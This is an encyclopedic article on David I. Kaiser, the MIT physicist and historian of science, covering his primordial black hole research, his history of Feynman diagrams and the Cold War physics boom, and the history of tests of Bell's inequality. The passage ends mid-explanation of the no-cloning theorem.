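# David I. Kaiser, physicist and historian of science at MIT

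## Education, posts at MIT and research in cosmology

David I. Kaiser (born 1971) is an American physicist and historian of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He holds the Germeshausen chair in the history of science in MIT's Program in Science, Technology, and Society (STS) and is also a professor in the physics department. He researches the first moments of the universe and helps design experimental tests of quantum theory. He also studies how politics, culture and a changing university system shaped physics in the United States during the Cold War. He is not David E. Kaiser, the historian formerly at the Naval War College.

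Historians of science use archives, publications and interviews to study how scientific knowledge, methods and institutions came about. Kaiser's historical work is mostly about modern physics, a field in which he also does research.

### Training and posts

Kaiser earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Dartmouth College in 1993. He then earned two doctorates at Harvard University, one in physics in 1997, with a thesis on cosmology, and one in the history of science in 2000, with a dissertation on physics education and research in the United States after the Second World War.

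He then joined the MIT faculty, where he won a university prize in the humanities in 2001. By 2012 he held the Germeshausen chair, headed STS and was a senior lecturer in the physics department, according to MIT News' *Historian/physicist David Kaiser wins Physics World's 'Book of the Year Award'*. Science for the Public's *Meet David Kaiser, Ph.D*, a biography for a January 2015 broadcast, lists him as professor of physics, which suggests that he was promoted between those dates. He later became the first associate dean for Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), an initiative of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing. He has since left that post, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in its profile of him as a trustee of its foundation. MIT lists him as chair of the editorial board of MIT Press.

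### Honours

Kaiser's first national honour was the LeRoy Apker Award, which the American Physical Society (APS) gave him in 1993 for outstanding undergraduate work in physics. The society elected him a Fellow in 2010 for publications that combine "deep knowledge of recent developments in the history, philosophy, and sociology of science" with "technical mastery of twentieth-century physics", according to the citation reproduced by MIT.

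Kaiser has won two book prizes from the History of Science Society. *Drawing Theories Apart*, on the spread of Feynman diagrams, won the Pfizer Prize for the best book in the field in 2007. *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, on the early history of quantum entanglement, was *Physics World*'s Book of the Year for 2012 and won the Davis Prize for the best book aimed at a general audience in 2013. Kaiser gave the society's George Sarton Memorial Lecture in 2016.

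In 2012 MIT named Kaiser a MacVicar Faculty Fellow, its highest honour for undergraduate teaching, and gave him the Frank E. Perkins Award for advising graduate students. The History of Science Society gave him its Joseph H. Hazen Education Award in July 2026 for outstanding teaching in the history of science. The selection committee cited his open course on twentieth-century physics, whose lectures had more than 300,000 YouTube views, according to MIT's *Professor David Kaiser Receives the Joseph H. Hazen Education Award* (2026).

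Published lists of winners also name Kaiser as the 2027 recipient of the Abraham Pais Prize. The $10,000 prize rewards outstanding scholarship in the history of physics, mainly books or a series of articles, according to APS's *Abraham Pais Prize for History of Physics*.

### From inflation to primordial black holes

Kaiser runs a research group on the early universe at MIT's Center for Theoretical Physics with Alan Guth, who proposed cosmic inflation around 1980. Inflation is a hypothetical burst of accelerating expansion in the first tiny fraction of a second. It would explain why opposite sides of the sky have almost the same temperature, even though without inflation light would never have had time to travel between them. It would also explain why space is nearly flat on large scales.

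In the simplest models, a single scalar field, a quantity with one value at each point in space, drives the expansion. The field starts high on a gentle slope of potential energy. As it rolls slowly down, its energy density hardly falls and space grows almost exponentially. At the bottom, the field oscillates and its energy turns into a hot plasma of particles, which begins the familiar Big Bang history. Physicists call this conversion reheating, and Kaiser has worked on it since early in his career.

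Inflation also provides the seeds of galaxies. The expansion stretches quantum fluctuations in the field to enormous size, and they become slight differences in density. The cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see, carries an imprint of these differences at a level of about one part in 100,000.

Kaiser's models add two ingredients from particle physics. They contain several scalar fields that interact with one another, as many high-energy theories do, and each field couples directly to the curvature of spacetime. This "nonminimal" coupling takes the form ξφ²R, where φ is the field, R measures the curvature and the number ξ sets the strength of the coupling. *Illuminating the Cosmos* (2024) explains that a quantum field in curved spacetime needs this term for renormalization, the procedure that removes infinities from the theory. Quantum corrections produce the term even if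 ξ starts at zero. The coupling also tends to grow with energy, and can be much larger than 1 at the energies of inflation.

A large ξ flattens the potential at high field values, as slow rolling requires. With several fields, the potential has ridges and valleys. The fields soon drop into a valley and follow it, so many different starting points lead to nearly the same predictions. Kaiser and his colleagues demonstrated this "attractor" behaviour, which matters because a model with several fields could otherwise predict almost anything.

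The same landscape can produce primordial black holes, which would have formed shortly after the Big Bang rather than from dying stars. In the standard approximation, the power of the density fluctuations is H⁴/(4π²φ̇²), where H is the expansion rate and φ̇ is the speed of the field, so a slower roll means larger fluctuations. If the fields meet a small bump late in their descent, they slow down sharply, and the fluctuations produced then are far larger than the rest. These have short wavelengths. The long-wavelength fluctuations that we see in the microwave background come from earlier in inflation, so the bump leaves them nearly unchanged. After inflation, once light has had time to cross a dense patch, gravity can pull the whole patch together, and the densest patches collapse into black holes.

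Kaiser worked out this mechanism with Sarah Geller, Wenzer Qin and Evan McDonough in *Primordial Black Holes from Multifield Inflation with Nonminimal Couplings* (2022). A well-known drawback is that the number of black holes depends so steeply on the height of the fluctuations that the bump needs almost exactly the right shape to make neither too many nor too few.

The later a primordial black hole forms, the more massive it is, because the region that collapses contains more matter. In *Ultra-High-Energy Neutrinos from Primordial Black Holes*, Klipfel and Kaiser (2025) put the typical mass at about a fifth of the total mass within the cosmic horizon at the time of collapse. Black holes that formed between 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds after inflation would therefore have masses of 10¹⁷ to 10²³ grams, comparable to those of asteroids. A black hole of 10²⁰ grams would be about as wide as an atom.

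Such holes are a candidate for dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together. Most proposals for dark matter involve a new kind of elementary particle, and decades of searching have not found one. Primordial black holes would move slowly and make themselves felt by gravity alone, which is how dark matter behaves, and they would need no particle beyond those already known. (The fields that drive inflation are still hypothetical, so new physics enters the story at an earlier point.)

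Observations have ruled out much of the possible mass range for primordial black holes. Holes much lighter than 10¹⁷ grams would give off radiation that detectors would have noticed, and surveys of distant stars would have detected holes heavier than about 10²³ grams bending starlight. *Close encounters of the primordial kind* (Tran, Geller and colleagues, 2023) found no constraint that stops holes between these masses from making up all of the dark matter. The wave nature of light and the finite size of the stars weaken the bending effect for small holes, so the starlight surveys don't cover this range, though astronomers once thought they did. Kaiser, a co-author of the 2023 paper, has helped propose two ways to look for the holes.

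### The Mars test

In a 2024 paper in *Physical Review D*, Tran and colleagues suggest using the Solar System as the detector. If black holes of 10¹⁸ grams made up all the dark matter, an average of 1.4 would be inside Jupiter's orbit at any moment, travelling at about 220 kilometres per second. Heavier holes would be proportionally rarer. Across the mass range of interest, the researchers expect at least one to cross the inner Solar System each decade.

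A hole moving that fast gives a planet a brief kick. If it has mass M and passes at distance b with speed v, it changes the planet's velocity by about

δv ≈ 2GM/(bv),

where G is Newton's constant. For a hole of 10²¹ grams passing at twice the distance between the Earth and the Sun, this comes to two billionths of a metre per second. Nothing quickly undoes the change, however, and in ten years it adds up to some 60 centimetres. Radio tracking of spacecraft on and around Mars gives the distance from Earth to Mars to within about 10 centimetres.

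The formula gives only a first estimate, because the result depends on where the planets are and the direction from which the black hole arrives. Kaiser and his colleagues therefore simulated flybys with and without the black hole and compared the resulting distances. In their example, a black hole of 10²¹ grams passed about 2 astronomical units (twice the Earth–Sun distance) from the Sun. The shift in the Earth–Mars distance exceeded 10 centimetres in about a year and reached a metre within ten years. The Moon is a less suitable target, even though lasers measure its distance to about a millimetre, because tides between the Earth and the Moon are strong enough to blur so small a signal and a simple simulation cannot handle them.

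An asteroid of the same mass would tug on Mars repeatedly as it orbited the Sun, while the black hole tugs only once as it passes. After that, the shift swings back and forth at the planet's usual rhythm, growing steadily larger, and astronomers could search their records for that pattern.

The waiting time is less certain. The rough formula gives 26 years of observation before one detectable flyby by a black hole of 10²⁰ grams becomes likely, and less for heavier black holes. Tran and colleagues offered their simulations as a proof of principle. The simulations included the Sun, the planets and a few smaller bodies, whereas the reference model of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory includes more than 1.3 million asteroids. Tran and colleagues argued that the missing effects would hardly alter the shift in distance, though these effects matter a great deal for predicting the distance itself.

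Other physicists soon disagreed about how much existing tracking data can reveal. Loeb (2024), in *Excluding Primordial Black Holes as Dark Matter Based on Solar System Ephemeris*, argued that the data already rule out primordial black holes as dark matter across much of the mass range from 10¹⁸ to 10²² grams. Black holes drifting in and out of the Solar System would make the mass inside it fluctuate, and Loeb took the data to exclude changes above 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ solar masses a year. *Comment on "Excluding Primordial Black Holes as Dark Matter Based on Solar System Ephemeris"* (2024) called such sensitivity implausible. The upper limit that this kind of data directly places on the density of dark matter near the Sun is 14,000 times the density astronomers expect there.

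Thoss and Burkert (2024) made the fullest check so far in *Primordial Black Holes in the Solar System*, using detailed simulations of the Solar System moving through a whole halo of black holes. They found that the shifts in the Earth–Mars distance are smaller than current measurement errors. Detection in the foreseeable future would require ranging about ten times more accurate, or a way to extract signals from well below the noise. Their conclusion is more cautious than that of Kaiser's paper, which held that existing and near-future data could plausibly be enough to detect the black holes. On present evidence, the Mars records neither reveal the black holes nor rule them out.

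### A neutrino from an exploding black hole

The second proposal concerns holes at the end of their lives. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes emit particles as if they were hot bodies, at a temperature of

T = ħc³/(8πGMk),

where ħ, c and k are the constants of quantum theory, light and heat. The mass M stands in the denominator, so a hole that loses mass gets hotter and then loses mass faster. The process ends in an explosion. Since the lifetime grows as the cube of the starting mass, only holes that began with about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ grams would be exploding now. These are much lighter than the holes that could make up the dark matter. But the collapse that forms primordial black holes produces a spread of masses, with a thin tail on the light side, and Alexandra Klipfel, Kaiser's co-author at MIT, looked with him at what that tail would do.

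They had in mind an event that KM3NeT, a neutrino telescope in the Mediterranean, recorded on 13 February 2023. It was the track of a particle that must have come from a neutrino of about 220 PeV, the most energetic ever reported. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that rarely interact with matter. One PeV is 10¹⁵ electronvolts, and 220 PeV is roughly 16,000 times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. IceCube, an older detector in the Antarctic ice, had recorded five events between 2011 and 2016 that left roughly 1 to 6 PeV in the instrument. No one has firmly tied any of these six events to a known source.

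According to Klipfel and Kaiser, a black hole starts to emit mostly at 1 PeV when its mass has fallen to 48 tonnes and it has less than a ten-thousandth of a second left before it evaporates. When its emission reaches 60 PeV, the low end of KM3NeT's energy measurement, its mass is 800 kilograms. One explosion would release about 10²⁴ neutrinos above 1 PeV, but only 2.4 × 10²⁰ above 60 PeV.

In their March 2025 preprint, Klipfel and Kaiser calculate that about 3,000 black holes would have to explode each year in every cubic parsec of our part of the galaxy to produce the IceCube neutrinos (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). That rate is just under the limit of 3,400 set by HAWC, a gamma-ray observatory in Mexico. The same calculation for the KM3NeT event gives a rate about 275 times higher, far above the limit. Klipfel and Kaiser therefore attribute the KM3NeT neutrino to a single explosion that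 happened, by chance, unusually close to Earth. Using the IceCube rate, they estimate a 5% chance of one such explosion within about 3,000 AU of Earth since 2011.

The 5% figure is the chance that a neutrino of this energy strikes somewhere in a square 100 kilometres on a side, which is far larger than KM3NeT, a detector on the scale of a kilometre. The distance at which an explosion would still deliver one neutrino shrinks with the width of the target. For a target of one square kilometre, that distance falls to about 30 AU, the distance of Neptune, and the paper's formula gives a chance tens of thousands of times smaller.

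The IceCube data are also consistent with the hypothesis that primordial black holes make up all of the dark matter, but so far give it little support. Klipfel and Kaiser report that, under this hypothesis, some plausible spreads of mass give explosion rates within about two standard deviations of the rate inferred from IceCube. But the error bars are so wide that a predicted rate of 1 explosion per cubic parsec per year is 2.13 standard deviations from 3,000, and a rate of zero is just as close.

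Other physicists have also questioned why KM3NeT detected the record neutrino rather than IceCube, which has been operating for longer and has a larger effective area. *Explaining the PeV Neutrino Fluxes at KM3NeT and IceCube* (2025) cites this puzzle and the mismatch between the two explosion rates as reasons to look beyond ordinary black holes. It proposes "quasi-extremal" black holes, which carry nearly as much charge as their mass permits, so they can be very light yet survive for billions of years.

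An exploding primordial black hole emits every kind of particle, including gamma rays, so a blast near enough to send a neutrino into KM3NeT should have left traces in other instruments if they were pointed the right way. Airoldi, Alves and colleagues (2025) examined the explosion hypothesis in *Could a Primordial Black Hole Explosion Explain the Extremely High-Energy KM3NeT Neutrino Event?* *Multi-messenger Constraints on a Primordial Black Hole Origin of the KM3-230213A Event* (2026) considers the combined evidence from different kinds of particle and calculates how much of the dark matter the holes would have to supply if the neutrino came from explosions spread across the galaxy rather than from one nearby.

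Klipfel and Kaiser suggest a test that needs only more neutrino detections. Dark matter is densest towards the centre of the Milky Way, so if black holes are the source of the neutrinos, more of the highest-energy events should come from that direction. Six events are too few to tell, and they have not yet predicted how large the excess should be.

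## How physicists are trained and how their methods spread

Kaiser's calculations in cosmology rest on quantum field theory, which students now learn largely by drawing Feynman diagrams. In his historical books, he asks how physicists come to share such methods. He argues that what physicists can do depends heavily on who taught them, who paid for their training and where they worked. *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) is about Feynman diagrams, *Becoming MIT* (2010) is about MIT, and several essays in *Quantum Legacies* (2020) are about American physics as a whole during the Cold War.

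### Two electrons and a photon

A Feynman diagram is a line drawing that stands for one term in a calculation of how particles interact. Richard Feynman devised the diagrams in the late 1940s for quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces. Kaiser explains them in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, a 2005 article drawn from his book, using one of Feynman's first examples, the repulsion between two electrons.

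In the diagram, time runs up the page and space runs across it. Two straight lines enter at the bottom, one for each electron. Partway up, the electron on the right emits a photon (a particle of light) and recoils. A wavy line marks the photon's path to the electron on the left, which absorbs it and veers away. The photon is "virtual", meaning it exists only during the exchange. The wavy line meets the straight lines at two points, which physicists call vertices.

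Each part of the drawing corresponds to a factor in a formula. Suppose that the electrons start at points 1 and 2 and end at points 3 and 4, and that the vertices are points 5 and 6. Without a constant and the matrices that keep track of the electrons' spin, the term is

A = e² ∬ K(3,5) K(4,6) D(5,6) K(5,1) K(6,2) d⁴x₅ d⁴x₆.

K(5,1) is the amplitude for an electron to travel freely from point 1 to point 5, and D(5,6) is the amplitude for the photon to travel between the vertices. Each vertex contributes one factor of e, the electron's charge. The integral sums over all the places and times at which the photon could leave and arrive. An amplitude is a complex number, and the square of its absolute value gives a probability.

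The electrons can also exchange two photons, or three, or more, and the full answer is the sum of all these possibilities. Every extra photon line has two ends, so it adds two vertices and a factor of e², which is about 1/137 in the appropriate units. A two-photon term is roughly 137 times smaller than the one-photon term, and a three-photon term is nearly 19,000 times smaller, so physicists can stop after a few terms and still get a good answer. The factor is only a rough guide, because each diagram has its own integral and the number of diagrams grows quickly. Two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways. Toichiro Kinoshita at Cornell University calculated the effect of a magnetic field on an electron using diagrams with up to eight vertices, and there are 891 diagrams with eight.

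### Dyson and the travelling postdocs

Before Feynman, physicists had been stuck on QED for more than a decade. Calculations beyond the first approximation gave infinite answers, because a virtual photon can have any amount of energy if it exists briefly enough. The algebra was also very long. When one of Werner Heisenberg's students attempted the first round of corrections in the 1930s, he ended up with hundreds of terms, some four or five lines long. Feynman's drawings gave physicists a checklist of the terms. Feynman then altered the integrals one at a time to remove the infinities.

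Feynman presented the diagrams in the spring of 1948 to a private meeting of 28 theorists in Pennsylvania, and the talk went badly. Julian Schwinger of Harvard had lectured for most of the day on a method that used no diagrams, and Feynman spoke late and in a hurry. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and others kept interrupting to ask how the drawings fitted the established principles of quantum theory, and some asked what rules he used to draw them. Feynman had not derived the diagrams from first principles and had published nothing on them.

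Confusion about Feynman's diagrams lasted for years. Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell and an expert on QED, needed repeated coaching. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged long letters to find out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation. As late as 1953, a Stanford professor thought it worth mentioning in a letter of recommendation that his student understood the diagrams.

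The diagrams spread mainly because of Freeman Dyson, an English mathematician who came to Cornell in 1947 to study physics. Dyson talked with Feynman throughout the spring of 1948 and on a drive across the country that summer, and then got to know Schwinger at a summer school in Michigan. No one else had spent so much time with both. Dyson proved that their methods and a third, by Tomonaga Sin-itiro in Japan, were mathematically equivalent. He also wrote step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and turning them into formulas, and showed how to remove the infinities from QED calculations of any complexity. His two papers appeared months before Feynman's own.

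That autumn Dyson moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the new director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was bringing in young theorists for two-year stays. Their offices were not ready, so Dyson and 11 others spent much of the term around desks in a single room, where he taught them to calculate with the diagrams. Two of them, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, worked out the electron's magnetic moment as 1.001147, in units where the simplest theory gives 1. The result agreed closely with experiment. (Eight years later other physicists found algebraic errors in it, which affected only the fifth decimal place.)

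The postdocs then took teaching jobs around the country and trained students of their own. Kaiser calls this the "postdoc cascade" and measures it in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Between 1949 and 1954, the Princeton postdocs and people they had trained submitted more than four-fifths of the journal's articles that used Feynman diagrams. Of the 114 authors, more than 80% were still graduate students or postdocs when they began using the diagrams. Most older physicists did not adopt them. One of Dyson's first pupils advised a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, which had no one from the Princeton network, to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school.

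Kaiser drew on archives, interviews and more than 500 scientific articles, according to CERN Courier's notice of the book (2006). He listed the articles with diagrams by journal, in Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union as well as the United States, and used letters and dissertation acknowledgements to trace who had taught whom. Dyson also shared the letters he had written to his parents at the time.

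The counts cannot prove that personal teaching was necessary, since the students who joined these groups were probably also the keenest on QED. The Soviet Union provides a partial test, because the Cold War cut its physicists off from the Americans. A few Soviet theorists learned the diagrams from published papers alone. They could do one kind of calculation well, but Kaiser finds that they did not pick up the looser uses that physicists elsewhere were improvising. Soviet physicists adopted the diagrams at a pace close to that of other countries only after workshops with Americans began in the mid-1950s. Kaiser therefore makes a moderate claim about tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words. He argues that texts could pass on part of the technique, but that people who worked together learned more of it.

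### Local styles

Most physicists used the diagrams for purposes other than the one Feynman had designed them for. Fewer than 20% of the *Physical Review* articles with diagrams from 1949 to 1954 calculated fine corrections in QED. More than half were about nuclear particles, which new accelerators were producing in great variety. The shortcut fails for these particles. Experiments put the counterpart of e² for the strong nuclear force at between 7 and 57, so terms with more vertices get larger, and physicists cannot ignore them. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi about calculations involving mesons, which were among the new particles: "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" Theorists kept drawing the diagrams anyway, as pictures of collisions or to sort out which particles took part in which reactions. A systematic method for calculating the strong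 force with them came only in 1973, when three theorists discovered that the force weakens at very short distances.

Each research group adapted Feynman diagrams to its own problems and taught its version to its students. Kroll's students at Columbia University kept to Dyson's rules, which mattered less to physicists at Rochester. At Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew and his students all but dismissed the rules. They hoped to build a new theory of nuclear particles on the diagrams and discard quantum field theory, from which Dyson had derived them. Kaiser writes that, with practice, one can tell from physicists' diagrams where they trained.

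The diagrams reached young theorists in Britain and Japan through similar personal contacts, but working conditions in the United States were different. American departments had far more students than before the war and large amounts of data from the accelerators. Kaiser argues that American theorists therefore valued methods they could teach quickly and use to calculate numbers to compare with experiments. Historians often describe American physics as pragmatic, and he traces much of that pragmatism to these conditions.

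### What reviewers said

The physicist Eugen Merzbacher (2006) reviewed *Drawing Theories Apart* for *Physics Today* and found it colourful and readable. He thought Kaiser was at his best on how word of the diagrams passed from one department to the next. Merzbacher had taken part in this himself. After a doctorate under Schwinger, he studied Dyson's lecture notes, and he and his colleagues in North Carolina taught each other the technique. His account fits Kaiser's picture of informal learning, although the group also relied on a written text.

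The philosopher Chris Smeenk, in *Tools without Theories*, called the book masterful. Both reviewers had doubts about the chapters on Chew, who called his programme "nuclear democracy" because it treated no particle as more fundamental than the rest. Kaiser connects the idea with Chew's political activity in the McCarthy years. Merzbacher thought this material was far too long and belonged in a separate publication, and he found the book's treatment of later particle physics sketchy. Smeenk did not find that Chew's politics explained much about his physics.

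Smeenk also asked whether the diagrams themselves made the contributions that Kaiser credits to them. Some steps in Euclid's proofs depend on the figure, for example to show that two lines cross. Dyson, by contrast, regarded Feynman's diagrams as an easy way to generate terms that the mathematics already contained. In the methods that led to Chew's programme, the main advance may have come from complex analysis (calculus with complex numbers) rather than the diagrams. Kaiser points out that textbooks usually introduce the diagrams long before they derive the rules, but Smeenk replied that the teaching order need not match the logical order.

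In his last chapter, Kaiser argues that physicists' journals and textbooks contain tools and calculations but no clearly bounded "theories", so historians should stop organising their accounts around how scientists choose between theories. Smeenk disagreed, arguing that theories differ in what they imply about the world, and that Newton's theory of gravity did not become a new theory when people first studied it with partial differential equations. He considers the history of tools a valuable complement to the history of theories, not a replacement for it. This seems right, and it does little to weaken the rest of the book, since the record of who learned from whom does not depend on which of them is correct.

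### Decisions at MIT

Kaiser edited *Becoming MIT* for the institute's 150th anniversary. The book covers decisions that changed MIT, beginning with its founding and its on-and-off plans to combine with Harvard. Other chapters deal with industrial sponsorship in the early twentieth century, military work in the Second World War, and the protests against weapons research during the Vietnam War. The book also covers a dispute with the city of Cambridge over recombinant DNA experiments, and MIT's response to discrimination against women on its science faculty.

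Kaiser's own chapter, "Elephant on the Charles", is about the years after 1945. Military contracts and rising enrolments had made MIT much larger, and its leaders had to decide what kind of university it should become, including how much room to give the humanities. Kaiser treats this growth as a change in MIT's character as well as its size.

### The enrolment bubble

*Quantum Legacies* collects essays on modern physics, several of them about the effects of student numbers. Kaiser gives detailed figures in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012). At the 1930s growth rate, American universities would have taken 18 years to double the number of physics doctorates they awarded each year. Between 1945 and 1951 the number doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in any other field. The number of universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970. The number of physics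 doctorates awarded each year peaked in 1971 and had fallen 47% by 1980, compared with 8% for all fields together.

Jobs disappeared even faster. The American Physical Society's annual meeting in 1968 drew nearly 1,000 applicants for 253 advertised jobs, according to a history chapter from Optica, the optics society. Three years later, Kaiser reports, 1,053 physicists competed for 53 jobs.

Economists usually explain such swings by wages. A shortage raises pay, too many students enter the field, and pay falls again. But these models have never accurately predicted the supply of American scientists. Kaiser prefers to compare the boom to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm, not a sober estimate of value, keeps prices high. His favourite example is the supposed Soviet lead in training scientists. In the 1950s Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT studied Soviet education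 at research centres that the CIA secretly funded. Both warned that Soviet and American degrees were hard to compare, partly because many Soviet students took correspondence courses with no laboratory work. Journalists and officials left out the warnings and repeated only the claim that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States.

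After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, leading physicists used the claim to argue for more training. Bethe repeated it in radio talks without knowing where it came from. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education and paid for some 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year. American universities were then awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Yet DeWitt's tables supported the ratio only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, without science or mathematics. In physics, the United States was awarding twice as many degrees as the Soviet Union.

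The boom ended around 1970 for several reasons. The Defense Department, which had supported the education of nearly all physics graduate students, began to doubt that basic research on campuses was worth the cost. The military stopped deferring the draft for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy then led to cuts in spending on defense and education.

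The comparison with a bubble works best for the years after Sputnik. Britain had a broadly similar university system, but Sputnik set off no new surge in physics doctorates there, which suggests that American politics had much to do with the surge in the United States. The comparison fits the rest of this history less well. The steepest growth came before the reports on Soviet training, when veterans were returning to university, and the fall had causes outside physics, whereas a financial bubble can burst simply because buyers lose confidence.

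Rising enrollments also changed what students learned. In 1928 Berkeley expected doctoral students to have "a good general knowledge of the entire field of physics", but few departments still asked for this after the war. One essay in *Quantum Legacies* describes how instructors with crowded classes in quantum mechanics spent less time on what the theory means and set more routine calculations, which were easier to mark. Research also became harder to follow. The *Physical Review* grew from fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 to more than 30,000 in 1974, and its editor advised readers to tear out the articles they wanted and throw the rest away. In 1960 the American Institute of Physics timed 36 graduate students looking up 15 articles in various indexes. Depending on the index, they averaged 1.4 to 6.2 minutes per article and followed 10 to 18 false leads.

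Another essay traces the phrase "the physicists' war", which people used during the Second World War for the urgent task of teaching elementary physics to soldiers. It came to mean radar and the atomic bomb only later. Physics Today's *More than a quantum chimera* praised the rigour of Kaiser's work on Cold War training and said the passages of memoir make the book more accessible. Philip Ball, in Physics World's *Quantum inheritance and the ongoing quest for meaning* (2020), wrote that a collection with no overarching message depends on how well it is written and how regularly it offers insight and entertainment. The magazine later listed the book among the year's best.

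Kaiser has long planned a book on the Cold War bubble in American physics, but it does not seem to have appeared. MIT describes *Quantum Legacies* as his latest book, and his own web page lists none on the bubble. For now, readers have to piece the argument together from his articles and essays.

In *The last crisis of US physics* (Physics Today, 2026), Julia Menzel describes nearly 25 years of growth, followed by campus protests against military research and deep cuts in science funding under President Nixon. The slump lasted 15 years and was worse for physics than the Great Depression. Kaiser attributes the end of the boom to the same pressures, and his idea of a bubble mainly concerns how the boom grew so large.

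Kaiser argued in 2012 that American universities have gone through repeated booms and busts. More than 100 American colleges and universities have stopped offering a physics major since 2008, according to *Physics departments face widespread closures* (Venzon, 2026).

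## Quantum entanglement as history and as experiment

Kaiser has written about the history of quantum entanglement and helped to test it. Measurements of entangled particles are correlated even when the particles are far apart. In *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011), he describes how a group of young physicists in California kept discussing entanglement in the 1970s, when most of their colleagues ignored it. He has since worked on experiments that use light from stars and quasars to rule out other explanations of the correlations.

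### Bell's inequality

Distant objects can be correlated for ordinary reasons. If you put each glove of a pair in its own box and post the boxes to different cities, whoever opens one box knows which glove is in the other. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that entangled particles, too, must have definite properties before anyone measures them, and that quantum theory is incomplete because it leaves these properties out. In 1964 John Bell proved that any theory of this kind limits how strong the correlations can be.

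Kaiser (2020), in *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality*, explains the version that most experimenters use, which John Clauser and three other physicists derived in 1969. A source sends out pairs of photons, one to the left and one to the right. The detector on the left measures polarization (the direction in which the light vibrates) at one of two angles, a or a′, and the detector on the right uses b or b′. Every measurement gives +1 or −1. E(a,b) is the average product of the two results when the settings are a and b, so it is 1 if they always agree and −1 if they never do. The experimenters then calculate

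S = |E(a,b) + E(a′,b) − E(a,b′) + E(a′,b′)|.

Suppose each photon already has a definite result for either angle at which it might be measured, and nothing done on one side affects the other. The possible results are A and A′ on the left, and B and B′ on the right, each equal to +1 or −1. For a single pair, the combination inside the bars is A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′). One bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2, so the total is +2 or −2 for every pair, and S, which comes from the average, cannot exceed 2.

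Quantum theory predicts that E = −cos 2θ for a suitable entangled pair, where θ is the angle between the two settings. If a is 0°, a′ is 45°, b is 22.5° and b′ is 67.5°, each of the four terms contributes −0.707, and S is 2√2, or about 2.83.

Clauser and Stuart Freedman ran the first test in 1972 at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, with detectors about four metres apart. Their result was equivalent to S = 2.39, more than five standard deviations above the limit. At Harvard, Richard Holt and Francis Pipkin got the equivalent of 1.73, which agreed with local causes, but they suspected an error and never formally published the result. Clauser repeated their experiment in 1976 and got 2.31. He also found that stresses in the glass of the apparatus strongly affected the correlations. Nearly every published test since then has violated Bell's inequality.

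### The Fundamental Fysiks Group

Clauser had to do his first test as a side project. Kaiser links the lack of interest to the postwar turn towards practical calculation. The *Physical Review* and many other journals gave little space to questions about what quantum theory means. Then the job market for physicists collapsed around 1970.

In May 1975 Elizabeth Rauscher and George Weissmann, two graduate students at Berkeley, founded the Fundamental Fysiks Group, which met on Friday afternoons for informal discussions. Its members included Clauser, Nick Herbert, Jack Sarfatti, Fritjof Capra and Henry Stapp, who had proposed a test of Bell's inequality in 1968. Several members hoped that entanglement might explain telepathy. They tried to reproduce experiments in "remote viewing", in which a person in a laboratory draws a distant scene that someone else is looking at, but found no statistically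 significant effect.

The group found money and an audience outside the universities. Its patrons included Werner Erhard, who ran self-improvement seminars, and it held workshops at the Esalen Institute, a centre of the New Age movement. Its papers circulated as photocopies and in *Epistemological Letters*, an informal newsletter on the foundations of quantum theory. Kaiser calls this setting "an anything-goes counterculture frenzy" (quoted in CERN Courier's *How the hippies saved physics*, 2012).

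Kaiser argues that the group brought philosophical questions back into physics and rescued Bell's theorem from obscurity, and his strongest example is an unworkable machine design.

### Herbert's design and the no-cloning theorem

In 1981 *Foundations of Physics* was considering a paper by Herbert, who had no academic post, about a device for sending signals faster than light. He called it FLASH, for "First Laser-Amplified Superluminal Hookup". *Quantum cloning*, a review by Scarani and colleagues, explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who share an entangled pair. A simplified version with photons goes as follows.

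Alice can measure whether her photon is polarized horizontally or vertically, or she can measure which of two diagonal directions it is polarized in. She chooses the type of measurement but cannot control the result. After she measures, Bob's photon behaves as if it had a definite polarization of the type she chose. Bob cannot tell from a single photon which type that was, because a horizontal-or-vertical measurement gives him each result half the time in either case.

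Herbert proposed that Bob put his photon through a laser tube that would turn it into many identical photons. Bob could then measure them all for horizontal or vertical polarization. If Alice had made the same type of measurement, all his photons would give the same result. If she had measured diagonally, about half would be horizontal and half vertical. Bob would know her choice at once, however far away she was.

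The journal asked Asher Peres to referee the paper. In *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name*, Peres recalls that he knew the paper was wrong, because it violated special relativity, but recommended it anyway because he expected that finding the error would lead to progress. The other referee, GianCarlo Ghirardi, recommended rejection. The paper appeared in 1982. That year William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, published the general objection to it. Herbert's scheme needed a machine that could copy a photon in any unknown state, which quantum theory does not allow.

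The reason is that quantum theory is linear. A particle can be in a superposition, a sum of two states such as a|ψ⟩ + b|φ⟩, where a and b are now numbers that give the share of each state. Any physical process acts on the two parts separately. Suppose that a machine T can copy |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩, two perfectly distinguishable states, onto a blank particle |0⟩. Ortigoso (2017), in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, gives the modern proof in two lines. The first is what the machine does to the superposition, and the second is what a true copy would be:

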